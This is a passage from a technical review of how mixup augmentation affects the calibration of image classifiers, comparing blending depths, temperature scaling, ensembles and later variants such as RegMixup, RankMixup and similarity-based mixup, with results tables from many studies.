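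$$\frac12\int_0^1 u \tanh\!\left(\frac{um}{2}\right) du - \frac16 = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

and its solution is $m = 3.54$, or 97.2% confidence. This is the same value as for the two-class linear classifier that Chidambaram and colleagues analysed. Here, though, it holds no matter how many nonlinear layers come before the blend. Giving different logits to different images of a class would not help, because the loss is convex in the logits.

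The compromise makes the network overconfident on most blends and less than fully confident on unblended images:

| Share of the first class | Target | Probability at $m = 2.60$ | Probability at $m = 3.54$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 63% | 67% |
| 70% | 70% | 74% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 83% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 89% | 94% |
| 100% | 100% | 93% | 97% |

Softer labels hardly change the result. At α = 2, the best confidence is 91.4% for pairs of different classes and 97.1% when same-class pairs are included. Higher values of α produce more blends close to half and half, but these have a logit near zero whatever $m$ is, so they do little to limit $m$. The same calculation with ten equally common classes gives a best confidence of about 98% at α = 1.

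Blending at the last layer should therefore prevent near-certainty without causing severe underconfidence on the training images. Hu and colleagues' network, trained with Manifold Mixup on CIFAR-10, was underconfident by almost ten points or more, so most of that underconfidence must have another cause. It could come from blends at earlier layers or from test images whose features lie between the classes.

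*Mixup Regularization* (El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version of the first step. For a linear classifier, blending the inputs is the same as blending the logits, or taking a weighted geometric mean of the two predicted distributions and rescaling it to sum to one. A ResNet averages each grid before the final layer, and this operation is also linear, so the result extends to features blended just before it.

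This is the "after stage 4" position in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. The lowest error there was 5.15%, practically the same as the 5.18% without blending. If the calculation is right, blending at that position should still have lowered the network's confidence, but they did not measure it.

### When more layers follow

A linear layer's logit changes at a constant rate with $\lambda$, so it can only approximate the ideal logit, $\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$, which is fairly flat in the middle and rises steeply near $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$. Nonlinear layers can come closer because their logits can curve in the same way.

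With input mixup, all 18 layers of the network come after the blend, so the calculation sets no limit on confidence. But if the network's output can't bend sharply enough near each training image, its confidence on unblended images may be well below the 97% of the linear case. This could explain why some networks trained with input mixup are so underconfident. How sharply the output bends probably depends on the network's size, its learning rate and how long it trains, which would help to explain why the same α gave such different ECEs under different training recipes.

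Confidence on test images also depends on where their features lie. Fisher and colleagues expect the features of some test images to resemble noisy versions of blended training features, which would place them in the low-confidence regions between classes.

Manifold Mixup combines these situations. A blend after the second stage passes through nine more layers that can respond to it nonlinearly, a blend after the third stage passes through five, and the same weights must handle blends from every eligible layer. The calculation for the last layer therefore can't predict the confidence of a network trained with eligible layers {0, 1, 2}.

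### Calibration at different depths

No image study appears to have moved the mixing layer step by step and measured ECE or NLL at each position. In 2025, Hu and colleagues compared input mixup with Manifold Mixup on ResNets but left hidden blending in transformers to others. In 2026, Nauen and colleagues measured the ECE of DeiT, a vision transformer, but blended only images. With input mixup, DeiT's ECE averaged 6.0% across their settings, about half the 12.2% of their ResNets. In *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples*, Manifold Mixup, which blends hidden features, raised ImageNet accuracy from 73.9% to 74.2% for a small vision transformer and from 76.3% to 77.5% for ResNet-50.

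The remaining evidence is indirect. Verma and colleagues used different eligible layers for different networks. For the 18- and 34-layer ResNets, these were the input and the first two stages. For WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network with ten times the usual number of filters, they were only the input and the first stage. The table shows how much lower NLL was with Manifold Mixup than with input mixup:

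| Network | Eligible layers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | {0, 1, 2} | 26% | 14% | 42% |
| PreActResNet-34 | {0, 1, 2} | 33% | 16% | 31% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | {0, 1} | 36% | 13% | 32% |

In the wide network, making only the first stage eligible for mixing improved NLL about as much as adding two stages did in the other networks. The second stage may therefore contribute little to NLL, although the networks also differed in width and training length. On CIFAR-10, input mixup raised the wide network's NLL from 0.162 to 0.173 even though its error fell from 4.0% to 2.9%, which again suggests underconfidence. When the first stage was also eligible, NLL fell to 0.111. Part of that improvement comes from fewer errors, and α also differed, as in the earlier comparisons, at 1 for input mixup and 2 for Manifold Mixup.

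*Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) compares the two methods' ECE over repeated runs, which most other comparisons lack. Each cell gives the mean and the standard deviation:

| Dataset | Input mixup | Manifold Mixup | Input mixup, after temperature scaling | Manifold Mixup, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.2 ± 0.2% | 2.1 ± 0.1% | 1.5 ± 0.01% | 1.6 ± 0.05% |
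| CIFAR-100 | 5.8 ± 2.8% | 5.3 ± 0.04% | 2.6 ± 0.01% | 3.1 ± 0.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 5.5 ± 1.1% | 6.6 ± 0.6% | 1.9 ± 0.02% | 2.1 ± 0.01% |

Before temperature scaling, the differences in ECE between input mixup and Manifold Mixup are no larger than the variation between runs. Input mixup has a spread of 2.8 points on CIFAR-100, so a single run is weak evidence about the effect of depth. After scaling, Manifold Mixup has a slightly higher ECE on all three datasets, so including hidden layers did not reduce the remaining errors in confidence.

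A toy experiment by El-Laham and colleagues shows that a hidden layer can also be a bad place to blend. They trained a small fully connected network on 100 points in three concentric rings, one per class. Averaged over ten runs, blending after the first hidden layer roughly doubled NLL compared with ordinary training. The basic form of their own method, which for classifiers amounts to blending the logits, was similarly inaccurate but had a competitive NLL. Rings are especially hard for blending because a straight line between two points on the outer ring can pass through both inner ones. The depth of blending can therefore affect accuracy and NLL differently, but this experiment doesn't show how a ResNet would behave.

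The closest comparison of how blending depth affects calibration comes from work on text. *MixUp Training Leads to Reduced Overfitting and Improved Calibration* (2021) tested BERT, a language model built from a stack of transformer layers, with blending at the input, at randomly chosen hidden layers, or in the summary vector that feeds the final classifier. Blending at random hidden layers gave the best calibration. On some tasks, a model trained this way on only 32 examples was at least as well calibrated as an ordinary one trained on the full set, though a well-calibrated model can still make many mistakes. On three harder tasks, blending the summary vector hardly affected predictive performance but clearly reduced test loss and improved calibration, as the calculation for a linear final layer would suggest.

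There is also some evidence that overconfidence builds up towards the end of an image network. Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models*, trained a network with eight exits on CIFAR-100 without mixup. ECE increased from the early exits to the late ones, and the reliability diagrams showed growing overconfidence. At the sixth exit, ECE was already 10.2%, with an accuracy of 74.2%. If the last layers of a ResNet behave similarly, late blending could reduce overconfidence even where it does not improve accuracy, and the best mixing layer for calibration may differ from the best one for accuracy.

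## When blending makes confidence too low

Lowering a network's confidence improves calibration only while its confidence exceeds its accuracy. Suppose a network is overconfident by 6 percentage points on every image, and mixup lowers its confidence evenly. A drop of 4 points reduces ECE from 6% to 2%, and a drop of 6 points reduces it to zero. But a drop of 10 points raises ECE to 4%, because the network is now underconfident by 4 points. The overconfidence error never rises as confidence falls. Thulasidasan and colleagues saw this pattern when they increased α.

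Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration*, measured it again while testing their own calibration method, BalCAL. They trained WideResNet-28-10 with input mixup at six values of α. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE:

| α | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixup | 91.3%, 6.4% | 70.8%, 21.6% | 95.1%, 3.3% |
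| 0.1 | 94.3%, 2.4% | 75.5%, 8.5% | 95.3%, 1.7% |
| 0.3 | 94.8%, 3.4% | 77.2%, 2.6% | 95.2%, 6.9% |
| 0.5 | 94.6%, 6.0% | 76.9%, 4.0% | 94.8%, 9.4% |
| 0.8 | 95.2%, 10.2% | 77.6%, 6.1% | 94.9%, 11.5% |
| 1 | 94.9%, 9.9% | 76.8%, 6.4% | 94.9%, 13.2% |
| 2 | 95.4%, 12.5% | 75.9%, 8.6% | 93.9%, 13.1% |

ECE was lowest at α = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and at α = 0.3 on CIFAR-100, where the ordinary network had by far the highest ECE. Ni and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 the network became underconfident once α exceeded 0.1, and the accuracies confirm this for the larger values. At α = 2, accuracy was 95.4%, so overconfidence can account for at most 4.6 of the 12.5 points of ECE, and at least 7.9 must come from underconfidence.

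Higher accuracy also removes some of the overconfidence. If the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was 97.7%. At α = 0.1, accuracy rose by 3 points, which would have reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 6.4 to 3.4 points even if confidence had not changed. Most of the improvement in ECE at that setting may therefore come from fewer mistakes.

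The table gives one value per setting, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. The ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 is also low, since the same network reached about 96% in the experiments of Verma and colleagues, so the best α may differ under a stronger training recipe.

### Datasets with little overconfidence to remove

If a network is already close to calibrated, even a moderate drop in confidence does harm. Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes (2020), in *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks*, trained residual, wide residual and densely connected networks on five datasets. Two of these, Birds and Cars, ask for the exact species or car model, and for them the networks had already trained on ImageNet. The averages over all networks were:

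| Dataset | Accuracy, without → with mixup | ECE, without → with mixup |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% → 96.0% | 3.4% → 4.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% → 80.0% | 11.6% → 3.7% |
| SVHN | 96.3% → 96.4% | 1.9% → 5.0% |
| Birds | 78.5% → 79.6% | 2.4% → 14.2% |
| Cars | 86.7% → 86.7% | 2.1% → 18.1% |

Mixup improved calibration only on CIFAR-100. Maroñas and colleagues argue that nothing in the method guarantees calibration. Mixup changes the label linearly along the line between two images, but calibration depends on how often each class occurs among images like those on the line. The labels match these frequencies only if the frequencies also change linearly, and Maroñas and colleagues suggest that they do on CIFAR-100.

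A simpler explanation also fits the results of Nauen and colleagues. CIFAR-100 was the only dataset on which the ordinary networks had much overconfidence to remove. On Cars, underconfidence must account for at least 4.8 of the 18.1 points of ECE with mixup, and probably far more, since accuracy didn't change and the ordinary networks were nearly calibrated.

### Blends that land on real images

On a calculator display, a 2 and a 5 laid over each other light all seven segments and form an 8. Mixup would label this picture "half 2, half 5", with no weight on 8. Hongyu Guo, Mao and Zhang, who proposed AdaMixUp, use the term *manifold intrusion* for when a blend lands on or near a real example but carries a soft label that contradicts it.

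A small invented example shows how this lowers confidence. Put three equally common classes on a line, with all cats at 0, all foxes at 1 and all dogs at 2. Suppose the network cannot distinguish points within 0.1 of the foxes, so it makes one prediction for everything between 0.9 and 1.1. Its loss there is lowest if it outputs the average label of the blends that land in this range. At α = 1, these are:

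| Pair | Share of all pairs | Chance of landing near the foxes | Average weight on "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two foxes | 1/9 | 100% | 100% |
| A fox and a cat or dog | 4/9 | 10% | 95% |
| A cat and a dog | 2/9 | 10% | 0% |

The average weight on "fox" is 86%, so the network gives every fox 86% confidence although no fox is ambiguous. Without the blends of cats and dogs, its confidence would be 99%. Because the foxes sit exactly halfway between the cats and dogs, more even blends make the conflict worse, and confidence falls from 96% at α = 0.2 to 46% at α = 32.

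A blend of two photographs seldom coincides with a real image that has a different label. Chidambaram and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with nearly every blend half and half, and it still classified the original CIFAR training images almost as well as a network trained without mixup. Such collisions, called manifold intrusion, therefore probably explain little of the underconfidence on CIFAR. The soft labels of nearby blends can lower confidence even without a collision.

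### Mixup after temperature scaling

Underconfidence would matter little if one could always correct it afterwards. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, tested whether temperature scaling removes the error from networks trained with mixup as well as it does from ordinary ones. They trained ResNets with 18, 50, 110 and 152 layers on four datasets and repeated each run three times. They held out 5,000 training images to fit the temperature, or 10,000 on Tiny-ImageNet. The averages over the four networks, before and after temperature scaling, were:

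| Dataset | No mixup | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.5% → 0.8% | 2.4% → 1.0% | 9.5% → 1.2% | 13.8% → 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6% → 0.7% | 2.5% → 1.1% | 6.5% → 1.1% | 11.3% → 0.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.8% → 2.5% | 5.2% → 1.7% | 5.6% → 2.4% | 8.9% → 2.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 21.5% → 1.3% | 9.1% → 1.6% | 3.3% → 1.5% | 6.3% → 1.9% |

Mixup had the lower ECE in 29 of 48 comparisons, each using one network, dataset and α, but after temperature scaling it had the higher ECE in 39. The result was similar when Wang and colleagues chose the temperature on the test images themselves, so a badly fitted temperature can't explain the higher ECE. Mixup also did worse with the two deeper networks than with the two shallower ones.

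CIFAR-100 is the main exception. There, α = 0.1 gave a lower ECE than ordinary training for all four networks, even after scaling.

The differences are much smaller after scaling, mostly below half a percentage point, and some may be too small to measure. With 15 bins and 10,000 test images, even a perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE of about 1.2% if its confidences were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The values for Tiny-ImageNet are hardly higher than that. The SVHN result is more convincing because all twelve comparisons favour ordinary training.

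The results for NLL are more mixed because NLL also depends on accuracy. According to the study's appendix, mixup at α = 1 improved the average NLL after scaling from 0.94 to 0.88 on CIFAR-100 but worsened it from 0.15 to 0.19 on SVHN. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on CIFAR-100 and fell by 0.4 points on SVHN. Someone who needs the best probabilities on CIFAR-100 and has images to fit a temperature would still do better with mixup.

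### Why a lower ECE can be harder to correct

Temperature scaling works best on a network whose confidence is consistently too high or consistently too low. As a hypothetical example, two binary classifiers are each 90% accurate on the easy half of the test images and 60% accurate on the hard half.

| Classifier | Confidence on easy images | Confidence on hard images | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.8% | 69.2% | 9.0% |
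| A, after scaling with T = 2 | 90% | 60% | 0% |
| B | 84% | 66% | 6.0% |
| B, after scaling with T = 0.88 | 87% | 68% | 5.6% |

Classifier A is overconfident because all its logits are twice as large as they should be, and halving them corrects its confidence on both easy and hard images. Classifier B has a lower ECE at first, but it is underconfident on easy images and overconfident on hard ones. The temperature in the table minimizes B's NLL, but no temperature gets its ECE below 5.3%, because any change that helps one group hurts the other.

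Soft labels could push a network from A towards B. They limit how far the logits can grow, which matters most on easy images, and so bring easy and hard images closer together in confidence. Wang and colleagues blame the part of mixup that shrinks every label toward the mean label. To test this, they trained variants that keep only some parts of mixup. The table shows averages over the four ResNets on CIFAR-100:

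| Training images | Labels | Accuracy | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One-hot | 74.9% | 2.5% |
| Blended (mixup, α = 1) | Blended | 78.5% | 2.6% |
| Shrunk toward the mean image | Shrunk toward the mean label | 71.0% | 4.7% |
| Ordinary | Blended with a random image's label | 76.4% | 4.1% |
| Blended within one class | One-hot | 73.8% | 1.8% |
| Blended | One-hot, from one of the two images | 75.1% | 2.0% |

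Both variants with softened labels but no blended images had a much higher ECE after scaling, and both variants with one-hot labels had a lower one. This supports the diagnosis. But full mixup also has soft labels, and its ECE was close to that of ordinary training, so matching each label to its blend seems to prevent most of the increase in ECE. The one-hot variants also lost most or all of mixup's gain in accuracy, so going back to one-hot labels is not a solution. Wang and colleagues instead propose recovering a separate prediction for each image in a blend.

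The results also fit an earlier test by Thulasidasan and colleagues, in which mixup no longer improved calibration when the blended images had hard labels. They measured ECE without temperature scaling, and networks trained with hard labels can be overconfident but still easy to correct with it.

### Classes that overlap

Chidambaram and Ge (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* that temperature scaling can fail too when two classes produce the same kinds of images, while a modified form of mixup succeeds.

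If 100 classes form 50 pairs, and both classes in a pair produce the same images equally often, the right prediction for any image is 50% for each class in its pair. An ordinary network instead memorises the label of each training image. Near an image labelled A, it gives A nearly all the probability and ranks A's partner no higher than the 98 impossible classes. Dividing the logits by a temperature never changes their order, so it can't raise the partner above the impossible classes. The best temperature gives A 50% and each of the other 99 classes about 0.5%, including the partner, which should have 50%.

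The average NLL is then 2.99, against 0.69 for the right probabilities. The excess is $\tfrac12\log(k-1)$ for $k$ classes, or 2.3 here. Uniform guessing gives an excess of $\log(k/2)$, or 3.9. Both excesses grow in proportion to $\log k$, and in this sense Chidambaram and Ge call the scaled network asymptotically no better than random.

Their theorem covers partial overlaps too, and allows a temperature chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities. It needs two assumptions about the network:

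- On every training image, the logit of the labelled class exceeds all others by more than $\log k$, and the other logits stay within a fixed distance of each other.
- The logit of the labelled class barely changes in a small neighbourhood around many of the training images.

There is some evidence for both. On CIFAR-100, the largest logit of a ResNeXt-50 averaged 18.6 on the training images and the second largest 5.5, a much wider gap than $\log 100 = 4.6$. An earlier version of the work, *A Uniform Confidence Phenomenon in Deep Learning and its Implications for Calibration* (2023), measured confidence while moving away from training images in random directions. Ordinary networks stayed almost 100% confident for 20% to 30% of the distance to the nearest image of another class, but networks trained with mixup did not. However, moving in a random direction mostly adds noise to a picture, so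 this result is weak evidence about confidence on a new photograph.

The assumption that all the wrong classes have similar logits is more doubtful. If the second-highest logit usually belongs to the other plausible class, temperature scaling can recover more of the right probabilities than the theorem implies.

The theorem shows that mixup's excess NLL stays below a fixed bound, however many classes there are and however much they overlap. Where two classes overlap, blends of neighbouring images from both cover the region, and their average label gives each class substantial weight. But the proof requires blends of $d+1$ images, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, which would mean 3,073 images for CIFAR. The proof also excludes pairs that are far apart, and assumes that classes without an overlap are well separated and that the blends cover nearly all the data. Chidambaram and Ge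 conjecture that blending two images is enough for real networks.

They tested ordinary mixup on ResNeXt-50 by creating overlaps with wrong labels. They paired each class with another and gave a share of its training images the partner's label. Each cell gives the NLL of an ordinary network after temperature scaling, then that of a mixup network without it:

| Dataset | No wrong labels | 25% wrong | 50% wrong | Uniform guess |
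|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.01 / 0.82 | 3.21 / 1.31 | 5.95 / 1.77 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.50 / 2.46 | 6.38 / 2.98 | 8.02 / 3.54 | 4.61 |
| SVHN | 0.69 / 0.34 | 1.68 / 0.85 | 4.18 / 1.50 | 2.30 |

Mixup has the lower NLL everywhere, and the gap widens as the share of wrong labels grows. On SVHN, this happened even though the ordinary network made fewer errors. But the ordinary networks' scaled NLLs are implausibly high. A very large temperature turns any prediction into a uniform guess, so a well-fitted temperature should not leave the NLL far above the uniform-guess value in the last column. On CIFAR-100 without wrong labels, the ordinary network's scaled NLL was 5.50, while Guo and colleagues reached 1.04 with a ResNet-110. In a test with two overlapping clouds of random points, the scaled NLL rose to 3.73, while a coin toss would have given 0.69. The temperatures were probably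 far from optimal, so the experiments don't show how mixup compares with properly fitted temperature scaling.

The theorem does not contradict the findings of Wang and colleagues, because the two concern different measures. In the example with 50 pairs of classes, the scaled network has 50% confidence and is right half the time, so its ECE is zero even though its probabilities for the remaining classes are badly wrong. ECE depends only on the chosen class, while NLL in this example depends heavily on the probability of the other class in the pair.

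When most images are unambiguous and a few thousand spare labeled images are available, ordinary training plus temperature scaling usually gives the lower ECE. But if many images could belong to either of two classes, and the user needs to know which two, the theorem gives a reason to change the training itself.

### Averaging several networks

An *ensemble* averages the predicted probabilities of several networks, which usually improves both accuracy and calibration. But averaging also lowers confidence. If one network gives an image 80% cat and 20% dog, and another gives it 40% cat and 60% dog, their average is 60% cat. The two networks had a mean confidence of 70%, while the ensemble has 60%. In general,

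$$\max_k \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)} \;\le\; \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_k p_k^{(m)}$$

where $p_k^{(m)}$ is the probability that network $m$ gives to class $k$. The two sides are equal only if some class has the highest probability in every network. An ensemble is therefore never more confident than its members are on average, and it is usually more accurate. This helps if the members are overconfident. If mixup has already made them underconfident, averaging widens the gap.

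Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, measured this on WideResNet-28-10 with α = 1. They tested ensembles of four separately trained networks and a cheaper kind, BatchEnsemble, whose four members share most of their weights. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE:

| Ensemble and dataset | Without mixup | With mixup |
|---|---|---|
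| Four networks, CIFAR-10 | 96.7%, 0.8% | 97.1%, 6.2% |
| Four networks, CIFAR-100 | 82.7%, 2.1% | 83.9%, 9.4% |
| BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-10 | 96.2%, 1.8% | 97.0%, 6.4% |
| BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-100 | 81.9%, 2.8% | 83.1%, 9.7% |

Mixup raised accuracy in every row of the table but also raised ECE by 5 to 7 points. For BatchEnsemble, the standard deviation of ECE over five runs was at most half a point, so chance can't explain the increase. On CIFAR-100, the reliability diagrams show that a single network trained with mixup was already underconfident and that the ensemble was more so. With a BatchEnsemble of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ECE barely changed, from 2.0% to 2.1%.

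Wen and colleagues attribute the underconfidence to mixup's soft labels. Strong label smoothing also worsened the expected calibration error (ECE) of their ensembles. AugMix, which combines several distorted copies of one image and keeps its label, did not cause underconfidence. With AugMix alone, an ensemble of four networks had an ECE of 0.6% on CIFAR-10, and adding mixup raised it to 2.7%. They also cite Rahaman and Thiery, who independently found the same underconfidence and proposed temperature scaling to correct it.

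## Variants that choose pairs, weights or losses more carefully

Ordinary mixup replaces every training image with a blend, draws every pair's mixing weight the same way, and mixes the labels in the same proportions as the pixels. All three choices can contribute to underconfidence or to errors that a single temperature can't correct. Five later methods each change at least one of these choices.

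### Training on clean images as well

RegMixup, which Pinto, Yang and colleagues proposed in 2022, keeps the ordinary loss on each unblended image and adds the mixup loss as a second term:

$$L = \ell\bigl(y_i, f(x_i)\bigr) + \eta\,\ell\bigl(\tilde{y}, f(\tilde{x})\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ sets the weight of the second term. With ordinary mixup, confidence on clean photographs depends largely on what the network learned from blends. RegMixup trains on the clean photographs directly, with their one-hot labels.

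The blends can then be much stronger. In *Beyond One-Hot Labels*, Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran RegMixup at α = 10, where more than nine in ten blends have a mixing weight between 0.3 and 0.7. A network can easily tell such blends from clean images, so their soft labels should lower confidence mainly on inputs that lie between classes. The first term of the loss is the same as in ordinary training, so RegMixup should protect against underconfidence better than against overconfidence.

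### Ranking confidences

A 70:30 blend of a cat and a dog may not deserve exactly 70% confidence, but the network should be less confident about it than about the clean cat. Noh, Park and colleagues (2023), in *RankMixup*, train only on this ordering. They use one-hot labels for clean images, ignore the soft labels of the blends, and add a ranking loss with a weight of 0.1. With one blend per image, this loss is

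$$L_{\text{MRL}} = \max(0,\; \tilde{c} - c + m)$$

where $c$ is the confidence on the clean image, $\tilde{c}$ the confidence on its blend, and $m$ a margin. The loss is zero once $c$ exceeds $\tilde{c}$ by at least $m$.

A second version, M-NDCG, adapts a score for search results and usually ranks a clean image and three blends together:

$$L_{\text{M-NDCG}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{q=1}^{Q} c_q/\log_2(q+1)}{\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \lambda_q/\log_2(q+1)}$$

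The clean image comes first, with $\lambda_1 = 1$, and the blends follow in decreasing order of the main image's share. The aim is for confidence to fall as that share falls.

Neither formula works as written. Two confidences always differ by less than 1, so every margin of 1 or more has the same effect on training. Yet Noh and colleagues used margins of 1 and 2, and their ECE on CIFAR-10 ranged from 1.0% at $m=2$ to 13.1% at $m=5$, so their code probably compares something other than probabilities, perhaps logits.

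In the second formula, raising any confidence lowers the loss. Suppose we have a clean image and three blends with mixing weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. A network that is 100% confident about the clean image and whose confidences on the blends match their weights has a loss of 0. A network that is 100% confident about all four images has a lower loss, −0.18. Either the program differs from the printed formula here too, or something else lowers the confidence.

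In experiments with ResNet-101, RankMixup with M-NDCG had a lower ECE than input mixup on all three datasets, but its accuracy was 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points lower. Increasing the number of blends per image from one to five reduced ResNet-50's ECE on Tiny-ImageNet from 3.3% to 1.3%. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, reduced the ECE with one blend to 1.4%, nearly as much as the four extra blends did. With five blends, the ECE after temperature scaling was 1.3%.

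### Recovering two predictions from two blends

Wang and colleagues wanted to keep mixup's accuracy without its soft labels. They train on blends but recover separate logits for each original image and compare those logits with the image's one-hot label.

They blend images $a$ and $b$ twice, with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and assume that the logits change linearly between the two images. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the logits of the two blends, this gives two equations with two unknowns:

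$$z_1 = \lambda_1 z_a + (1-\lambda_1) z_b, \qquad z_2 = \lambda_2 z_a + (1-\lambda_2) z_b$$

Their solution is

$$\hat{z}_a = \frac{(1-\lambda_2)\,z_1 - (1-\lambda_1)\,z_2}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}, \qquad \hat{z}_b = \frac{\lambda_1 z_2 - \lambda_2 z_1}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}$$

(The published formula for $\hat{z}_b$ has $z_1$ and $z_2$ the wrong way round.) The network then trains on $\hat{z}_a$ and $\hat{z}_b$ with ordinary cross-entropy.

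Recovering $\hat{z}_a$ from two blends that are too similar amplifies errors. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, $\hat{z}_a = 1.33 z_1 - 0.33 z_2$, so independent errors of equal size in $z_1$ and $z_2$ grow by a factor of 1.4. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, $\hat{z}_a = 5.5 z_1 - 4.5 z_2$ and the factor is 7. The best version therefore requires the two weights to differ by more than one half. It also recovers the features of both images after each block inside the network, blends them again with new weights, and passes them on.

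Averaged over the same four ResNets as in their tests of ordinary mixup, the accuracy and the ECE after temperature scaling were:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Input mixup, α = 1 | Decoupled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.9%, 0.8% | 95.5%, 1.1% | 96.3%, 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7%, 0.7% | 96.2%, 0.9% | 96.1%, 0.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.9%, 2.5% | 78.5%, 2.6% | 78.3%, 2.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 47.8%, 1.3% | 46.4%, 1.9% | 50.5%, 1.4% |

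Decoupled training nearly matched mixup's accuracy on the CIFAR datasets and exceeded it on the others. After temperature scaling, its ECE was lower than mixup's on all four datasets, though the differences from ordinary training were mostly too small to matter. Because the method trains on one-hot labels, the network may well be overconfident before scaling.

The same equations also work at test time on a network already trained with mixup. With 15 passes per test image, they lowered ECE after scaling in 13 of 16 cases. But an ensemble of separately trained mixup networks was more accurate, so the extra passes are hard to justify.

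### Weights that depend on distance

In *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc argue that blends of very different images are the most likely to carry a wrong label, because they tend to land far from both classes. Their method, Similarity Kernel Mixup, still pairs images at random but blends similar ones strongly and dissimilar ones weakly:

1. Run the clean batch through the network and take the features just before the final linear layer.
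2. For each pair, compute the squared distance between the two images' features and divide it by the batch average. Call the result $\bar{d}$.
3. Compute $\tau = \tau_{\max}\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{\bar{d}-1}{2\tau_{\text{std}}^2}\right)$.
4. Draw the pair's mixing weight from Beta(τ, τ), blend the pixels and labels as usual, and train on the blend.

The usual settings, $\tau_{\max}=1$ and $\tau_{\text{std}}=0.25$, make τ change sharply with distance. A pair at the average squared distance has τ = 1, the same as ordinary mixup at α = 1. At half the average, τ is 55 and nearly all blends are close to half and half. At one and a half times the average, τ is 0.018, and in about 96% of blends one image makes up at least 90% of the mix.

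Images of the same class usually have similar features, so many of the strongest blends probably combine two images from one class and keep a one-hot label. This alone makes the labels less soft than in ordinary mixup with equally strong blends.

Bouniot and colleagues support the idea with a theorem, an observation and an experiment. The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability of a wrong label, and the bound grows with the distance between the classes. But the previous step in their proof gives a bound that is at least as high and, when the classes are separate, doesn't depend on distance. The theorem therefore doesn't show that distant pairs are worse.

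The observation is more convincing. It comes from an experiment in which a ResNet-18 trained without mixup classified 10,000 blends of test images. The further apart the two images in a blend were, the less often the network chose either of their classes.

The experiment compared ResNet-34 models trained on only the nearer pairs with models trained on only the farther pairs, in five matched comparisons per dataset. On CIFAR-10, the nearer pairs always gave the lower ECE, for example 3.0% against 4.6% when each group held half the pairs. On CIFAR-100, they did so in only two of the five comparisons. Distance also can't explain why excluding either extreme helped on CIFAR-10, where ECE fell from 12.3% to 3.7% without the farthest tenth of pairs and to 4.4% without the nearest tenth. Perhaps images without a partner stayed unblended, which would have added clean images to the training, as RegMixup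 does.

Whatever the reason, the full method combined the accuracy of strong mixup with the ECE of weak mixup:

| Training of ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 accuracy, ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Input mixup, α = 0.1 | 95.4%, 2.0% | 76.0%, 3.1% |
| Input mixup, α = 1 | 96.0%, 12.3% | 78.1%, 11.9% |
| Distance-based, τ_std = 0.2 | 96.3%, 1.8% | 78.1%, 2.7% |
| Distance-based, τ_std = 1 | 96.3%, 5.9% | 78.5%, 8.7% |

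The last two rows show that ECE depends heavily on $\tau_{\text{std}}$, as it did on α. A simpler version may be nearly as good. With ResNet-101 on CIFAR-100, using α = 5 for pairs closer than average and α = 0.1 for the others gave 79.4% accuracy and an ECE of 5.1%, or 1.6% after temperature scaling.

### Generated images between two classes

Luo and colleagues argue that what a network learns about confidence from overlaid images may not carry over to real photographs. Their method, Calibration-aware Semantic Mixing (CSM), instead trains on synthetic images of things between two classes, such as an animal with features of both a cat and a dog.

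A pretrained diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, generates eight images from the same noise. The requested class shifts gradually from $j$ to $i$, so the layout stays similar while the object changes. The object may change abruptly, though, and a request for 50% cat can produce an obvious dog. CSM therefore estimates the label again with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. If $E(\tilde{x})$ is CLIP's feature vector for the generated image and $P_i$ the average vector for real images of class $i$, the image's position between the two classes is

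$$\lambda_E = \frac{(E(\tilde{x})-P_j)^{\top}(P_i-P_j)}{\lVert P_i-P_j\rVert^2}$$

and the weight of class $i$ in the soft label is

$$\lambda = \sigma\bigl(s\,(\lambda_E - \tfrac12)\bigr)$$

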